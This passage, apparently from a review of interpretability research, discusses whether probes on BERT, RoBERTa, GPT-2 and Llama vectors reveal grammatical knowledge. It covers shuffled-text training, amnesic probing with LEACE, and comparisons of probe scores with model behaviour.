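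BERT did less well with the structural probe. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared the models with a fixed rule that picks the most common tree for a sentence of a given length, ignoring the words, and so scores the same on both versions of the sentences. BERT's lead over this rule in rank correlation fell from 0.078 on the original sentences to 0.037 on the altered ones, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly worse than linking each word to the next (0.584).

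A probe trained on ordinary sentences may learn to use meaning even when the vectors also contain the grammar, so these drops don't show that the models know less grammar than people thought. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say a fair test of the models would train the probe on nonsense as well, but they had only 1,361 invented words. Their handling of split words may also have contributed to the drops. When a model split a word into pieces, they used only the first piece's vector, and models probably split invented words often. The "-es" that marks "druses" as a verb could then be in a piece the probe never received.

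*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) used similar sentences without a syntactic probe. It compared how well models handle phrase-based grammars and artificial grammars based on word position. The phrase-based grammars had a smaller advantage in nonsense than in English, but every model showed it.

### Training on shuffled text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) changed the model's training text rather than the test. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. One shuffled sentence begins "be They angel's also but trumpets, genus related". In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together. In the most extreme version, they drew words at random according to their frequency,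 which also removed information about which words occur in the same sentence.

They then trained the probes from *Pareto Probing* on normal sentences. The table gives the results for newspaper text with the more flexible probes. The last column gives the results of a test without a probe, in which the model must give the grammatical form of a word a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, such as "bark" over "barks" in "The dogs near the gate bark". Guessing would score 50%.

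| Training text | Part of speech | Arc labels | Parsing | Choosing the grammatical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.1% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| Shuffled in groups of four | 97.0% | 93.5% | 85.6% | 70.7% |
| Shuffled word by word | 95.3% | 91.1% | 79.4% | 70.7% |
| Random words | 94.1% | 90.0% | 80.1% | 50.1% |

A high parsing score does not prove that a model has learned syntax. The model trained on random words could not have learned how English words combine, and it chose between grammatical and ungrammatical forms no better than chance. Yet a parser trained on its vectors found the correct head for 80.1% of words.

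The model trained on normal word order outscores the one trained on sentences shuffled word by word by 7.6 points on parsing, 2.9 on arc labels and 1.7 on parts of speech. But it makes about a third fewer errors on each task, so by that measure parsing is no better than part-of-speech labelling at detecting whether a model learned from real sentences.

The hypervolumes are even less favourable to the parsing probe. On the English Web Treebank, Sinha and colleagues report 0.53 for the normal model and 0.51 for the one trained on random words. In *Pareto Probing*, the released RoBERTa scored 0.54 and fastText only 0.40. The two studies' scales may not match exactly, but the similar RoBERTa scores suggest they are close. If so, a model that learned nothing about grammar would still have most of RoBERTa's lead over fastText. This fits the suspicion that contextual vectors outperform fastText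 on parsing largely because they record each word's position.

The parser also contributes a lot to the scores. When Sinha and colleagues used a state-of-the-art parser that processes context with its own LSTMs, all six models scored between 90.5% and 91.2% on web text, and the model trained on text shuffled word by word scored highest.

Some much simpler tasks separated the models better. On a task designed by Conneau and colleagues, detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped, the normal model scored 81.8% and the model trained on word-by-word shuffled text scored 58.4%. On another of their tasks, judging the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, the shuffled model did better, with 40.2% against 36.0%. How much a task depends on word order seems to matter more here than how difficult it is.

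The probe-free tests have weaknesses too. On a set of Wikipedia sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, the normal model chose the right verb form 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%. But on a third set, where random words had replaced the originals, both scored about 68%, and separately trained copies of the same model varied widely.

### Traces of order in shuffled text

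In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that shuffling had not removed all information about order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before RoBERTa's tokenizer split them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. The model could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter.

Short sentences also preserve some order by accident. Sinha and colleagues didn't allow any word to keep its position, so "love is blind" could only become "is blind love" or "blind love is", and each keeps two original neighbours together. Sentence length provides a weaker clue, because some words are more common in short sentences. Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models to check these explanations. Shuffling the text after splitting it into pieces removed much, but not all, of the pattern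 in the models' position vectors. The pattern vanished when they also replaced the pieces with random ones drawn by frequency.

They then trained linear probes to tell which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 examples, the probe was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the one trained on text shuffled word by word, and 50% for a model without position vectors. They conclude that shuffled models contain substantial information about natural word order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because position vectors already encode where each word is, and a model could preserve that information without having learned anything about English. An untrained network with position vectors would have been a useful baseline.

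The results on parsing and language understanding are more helpful. The shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words, so an average over all links hides some of what it failed to learn. It also did much worse than the normal model on some tasks that depend on who did what. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who explained the theory to work out who "he" is. On WinoGrande, a large set of such puzzles, the normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

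The reply weakens the claim that models hardly need word order during training, but it does less to support the parsing probe. The parser also did well on vectors from a model trained on random words. That model never saw a real sentence, so the traces from short sentences can't explain the result.

### When meaning and grammar disagree

Invented words remove the clues that meaning gives about a word's grammatical role. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, instead used sentences in which those clues are misleading. In "The onion chopped the chef", the meanings of the words suggest that the chef is the subject, but the grammatical subject is the onion.

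Researchers trained probes with one small hidden layer to tell subjects from objects, using 864 ordinary examples of each, and ran them on every layer of BERT and GPT-2. They called a noun typical if a probe on its word-type vector predicted its role correctly. For typical nouns, accuracy was high in every layer. For the others, it was low in the early layers, rose through the first half of BERT and became high only after the middle.

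Most nouns in ordinary text are in typical roles, so an average over all nouns would make even the lowest layers appear to encode grammatical role. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar problem with syntactic probes, which researchers have mostly judged by total scores on large collections of natural text.

The probe fails in the early layers partly because of how atypical nouns are defined. They are the nouns that a probe on word-type vectors gets wrong, so a probe on early-layer vectors, which have hardly changed from those, will also get most of them wrong. But the definition can't explain why the probe succeeds in later layers.

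A second test avoids the problem. Papadimitriou and colleagues automatically swapped subjects and objects in treebank sentences, producing sentences such as "A hand raises her girl". The original and swapped versions contain the same words, so a noun's meaning and the other words in the sentence can't distinguish the two. In the higher layers, probes identified the nouns' roles with high accuracy in both versions. This is much better evidence that the vectors reflect context than an average part-of-speech score is.

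The probe might still have used a rough rule, such as calling the earlier noun the subject. One experiment checked this by training and testing probes on sentences whose words had been shuffled, with no word moving more than two places. This shuffling preserves each word's rough position, but accuracy on atypical nouns dropped almost to chance.

Scrambling also separates neighbouring words, so it doesn't rule out a more precise shortcut based on the next word. In "The onion chopped the chef", a verb comes right after "onion". If the vector for each noun recorded the next word, the probe could learn that nouns followed by verbs are usually subjects. Sentences such as "The onion that the cook bought yesterday chopped the chef" would be a harder test, since the subject is far from its verb.

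### Reading the neighbouring words

BERT's vectors contain a lot of information about neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, used a probe to predict a nearby word from the vector of one word, out of 8,282 possibilities. The table gives the best result from any layer.

| Word to name | BERT's best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
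| Next word | 3 | 62.3% |
| Previous word | 2 | 51.2% |
| Two words away | 6 | 24.2% |
| Three words away | 5 | 14.7% |

Probes on layer 0, before BERT mixes in context, score only 6% to 12% on these tasks. These scores probably understate how useful the information is, because a probe that confuses "chopped" with "chops" has still identified a verb.

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe succeeds by using only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that researchers should be able to reject this hypothesis before claiming to have found linguistic structure, and that none of the usual comparisons lets them do so. Word-type vectors and control tasks contain no information about the neighbours, so a probe that beats them may still be relying on neighbouring words alone. An untrained encoder preserves the neighbours' identities, but a trained model could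 beat it just by storing them in a form the probe can use more easily.

The hypothesis also offers another possible explanation for why part-of-speech accuracy peaks in lower layers than accuracy on sentence structure. Part of speech depends mostly on a word and its immediate neighbours, which BERT's lower layers record best. Links between words depend on more distant words, which are easiest to recover from the middle layers. The pattern could therefore arise even if BERT doesn't analyse a sentence in the same stages as a linguist.

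Giving the probe less training data didn't help to reject the hypothesis. Kunz and Kuhlmann expected that if BERT's sixth layer encoded relations between words, its lead over layer 0 would grow as examples became scarce. Instead, layer 0 did better than the sixth layer at naming relations when the probe had up to 1,024 examples. With ELMo, they lengthened the word-only vectors by joining each one to a copy of itself. This added no information, but the longer vectors beat ELMo's first contextual layer until the probe had more than 2,048 examples. The length of the vectors can therefore affect a comparison made with little training data.

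The literal context-only hypothesis does not fit well with the untrained LSTM's results, because it was the best at identifying neighbouring words but worse than trained models at tagging. It is still possible that trained models store the neighbours' word classes instead of their identities. But vectors that store word classes already contain some grammar, so this looser version is hard to distinguish from the view it was meant to challenge.

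### Encoding and use

All these experiments test what a probe can extract from a model's vectors. If a probe can extract a property, researchers usually say the model encodes it. The model uses the property if its predictions would be different without it. A probe can't show that the model uses a property, because the probe is a separate classifier that has no effect on the model's predictions.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by erasing a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. For parts of speech, the method works like this:

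1. Train a linear probe to predict the part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe used from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe hardly does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

For a single direction *w*, the removal is

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Afterwards *w* · *h*′ is zero for every word, so a linear probe can learn nothing from that direction. Removing any direction might make BERT's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer when the input includes the word BERT has to predict.

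| Property removed | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

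A probe can tell fairly well where phrases begin, but removing that information doesn't hurt BERT's performance, so BERT apparently doesn't need it at this point. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, including when BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training. In that test, removing the 12 part-of-speech classes cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal cut it only to 54.6%.

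Changing the vectors can show whether BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words. A probe score can't show this, and neither can a lookup table, even though the table can match most of the probe's accuracy.

The damage varied widely by part of speech. For hidden words, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and".

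Part of speech and word identity are also hardest to separate for function words. English has few determiners, so erasing what they have in common erases much of what identifies "the". Elazar and colleagues checked for such side effects by adding the correct tags back to the altered vectors and retraining the final layer. Accuracy on visible words rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. This suggests that the missing tags explain most of the loss, although doing the same with the unaltered vectors also raised accuracy by 3 or 4 points.

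### How large the damage really is

Removing 264 of 768 directions is a crude intervention. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that need only one direction per class. Mean projection finds the direction from the average vector of a class to the average of all the others. LEACE comes with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. These are the results for the 12 parts of speech, with visible words:

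| Method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy afterwards | Word prediction | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 240 | 33.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 12 | 24.1% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 12 | 25.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Always guessing the most common class would score 31.8%, so the newer methods removed the tags at least as thoroughly as the old one. But they caused losses of only 7 and 4 points, compared with 32 in the original experiment. Most of the original loss must have come from the repeated probes removing other information along with the tags.

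The result for the 45 finer classes holds up better. Mean projection cut word-prediction accuracy to 65.4% and LEACE cut it to 71.0%, while random removal left it at about 94%. The older method of repeated probes gave no evidence that the tags mattered. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran it, accuracy fell to 14.6% after they removed the tags, but it fell further, to 4.9%, after they removed as many random directions.

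Part-of-speech information therefore affects BERT's predictions, but much less than the first study suggested, at least for coarse classes. Models that predict the next word seem to rely on it too. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, found that erasing part-of-speech information made every such model it tested considerably worse at predicting text, while random erasure had little or no effect. It also found that an older removal method would have exaggerated the damage.

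### Probes and what models do

If probes measured what models use, models with better probe scores should also handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared the two in 32 open-weight models. The syntactic features they extracted with probes did not predict how well a model did on targeted tests of English grammar. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had found that probe scores predicted fairly well which model would make the better parser, but a parser learns from the same kind of trees as the probe, whereas the grammar tests measure what the model does by itself.

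A model may also fail to use information that a probe finds easily. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) used sermons by Augustine of Hippo, who often set phrases of the same form side by side, as in "health might be wounded, life might die". The task was to take one such phrase and rank other passages by how closely they parallel it. A score of 1 means that all the true parallels came first. A probe on the vectors of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.93, but the model scored only 0.18 when asked to rate the passages.

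McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the rhetorical structure but can't use it when prompted. A simpler explanation is that the probe could have succeeded by detecting which passages were close together, much as a parsing probe can benefit from word positions. Parallel phrases tend to be next to each other, and in the paper's own baseline, a classifier that received only the distance between passages scored 0.98, better than the probe. Adding the model's vectors didn't change that score. The prompt, however, listed 20 passages in random order to hide the distance between them.

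The prompted score of 0.18 is also about what a random ranking would average if one passage in 20 were correct. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 with the same kind of prompt, so the wording of the passages is enough to solve the task. But Llama's low score could mean that it didn't recognise the parallels, or that it was too small to follow the instructions. On a second task, matching stories with the same moral, the probe and the prompted Llama model both scored about 0.35. Distance within a text couldn't help the probe on this task, because each story was separate.
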